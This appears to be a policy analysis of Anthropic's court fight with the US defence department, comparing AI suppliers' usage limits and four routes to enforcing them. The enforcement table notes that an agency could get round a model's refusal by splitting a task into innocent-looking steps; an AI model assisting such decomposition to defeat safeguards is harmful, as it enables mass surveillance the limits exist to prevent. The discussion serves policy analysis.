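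On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreign actors to nearly every government contractor, that Hegseth skipped the law's protections for suppliers, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation. It also says the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process. The most likely example is the court's August decision that the department should have given the company Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

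Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials support a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that backed the government earlier, opposes one. The government also opposes one and told the court on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

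The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Full courts rarely do, but Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Even a complete victory would leave Anthropic in the same position as Lin's ruling did. It could compete for defence work, but the government would not have to accept its terms.

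### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two sides reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", in addition to the data centre arrangement and the later bar on "intentional" domestic surveillance.

In a memo to staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei called this layer "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, but his objection that a model cannot tell whether a person will review its answer applies regardless of who makes it.

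The limits that Google and xAI have accepted are less clear. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers would "never hold any veto power" over the department. If officials carried out his January instruction on "any lawful use", the two companies' contracts set no limits beyond those in law.

| Supplier | What its terms rule out | How it enforces them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
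| Anthropic | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Contract, with some refusals built in by training | It cannot see how the department uses Claude, and the department has excluded it |
| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance, and running its models inside weapons | Contract, data centres and a safety layer | The word "intentional", and networks that link data centres to drones |
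| Google and xAI | Probably nothing that is lawful | The law alone | The department's own lawyers interpret the law first |

The one advantage of OpenAI's arrangement over Anthropic's is that the department agreed to it. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a safety layer that blocked a lawful request could count as "manipulating" the product, just as Claude's training did. OpenAI is safe from a designation as long as the department is content with the layer, so its limits probably hold only against uses the department doesn't much want.

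### Limits in legislation

Congress could bind the government to limits that suppliers cannot enforce. The Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put limits on autonomous weapons into law, but its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in some other bills.

A new statute would also change what existing contracts for "any lawful use" allow. If Congress required a warrant for bulk purchases of location data, analysing data bought without one would immediately stop being a lawful use of every supplier's model, and no contract would need renegotiating.

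The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Reports could help Congress spot failures that would otherwise stay classified. But a company that can't see what happens on a classified network has little to report, so such a bill would work much better if it also required the Pentagon to tell suppliers, or Congress directly, when a model fails.

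Congress could also settle the fight over the 2018 law with a small change. If it replaced "any person" with "an adversary", as in the older law, agencies could still exclude a supplier that might sabotage them, but could no longer treat openly stated contract terms as a security threat. Agencies would act somewhat more slowly against a domestic company whose product really was unreliable, though they could still decline to buy it.

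### Four ways to enforce a limit

The table lists what might stop an agency from using a frontier model to profile a million Americans with location records it has bought.

| Route | What could stop the agency | How the agency could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | An official who reads the terms and objects | Keep quiet, or use a supplier without the term |
| Technical design | A model that recognises the task and refuses | Split the work into innocent-looking steps, or use another model |
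| Statute | A ban on the practice, backed by courts and inspectors | Secrecy, or a narrow reading by its own lawyers |
| Staff refusal | Analysts or engineers who won't do the work, or who expose it | Replace them, or automate their jobs |

Contract terms are the quickest conditions to write and the easiest to lose. Anthropic's lasted until the department objected strongly enough to change suppliers. They probably had some effect before then, since the department spent months trying to remove them. But they applied to only one company's model, and the department had others within hours.

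Some critics of the industry prefer technical limits because they don't depend on the customer's good faith. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes these limits riskier for a supplier to use against a government. The better a built-in refusal works, the stronger the case that the supplier is interfering with the product, unless the department agreed to the refusal beforehand. A supplier could reduce this risk by listing in advance every kind of request its model will refuse and letting the department test the list. That would address the fear of unexpected refusals, but it would not help if the department wanted a refused task done.

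Employees can refuse to do work that their employer has accepted. Protests by Google's employees led the company to leave Project Maven, but the project continued without it, and Google is again among the department's suppliers. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while their employers went on doing business with the department. Engineers' refusal would matter more if the government used the Defense Production Act. The government might be able to make a company hand over an existing model, but training a new one without the old limits takes people with rare skills, and they can resign. That protection will shrink as AI does more of the training work.

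A statute is the only one of the four that binds both the department and every supplier, and it doesn't give a private company a say over military operations. Enforcing it still takes someone with access to classified work. The supplier has no such access, and an official who reports a breach takes a personal risk. Contracts could help if Congress required agencies to log how they use frontier models and to show the logs to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each agency. Inspectors could then check the logs against the supplier's terms as well as the statute, and report breaches to Congress without an engineer or analyst having to leak them.
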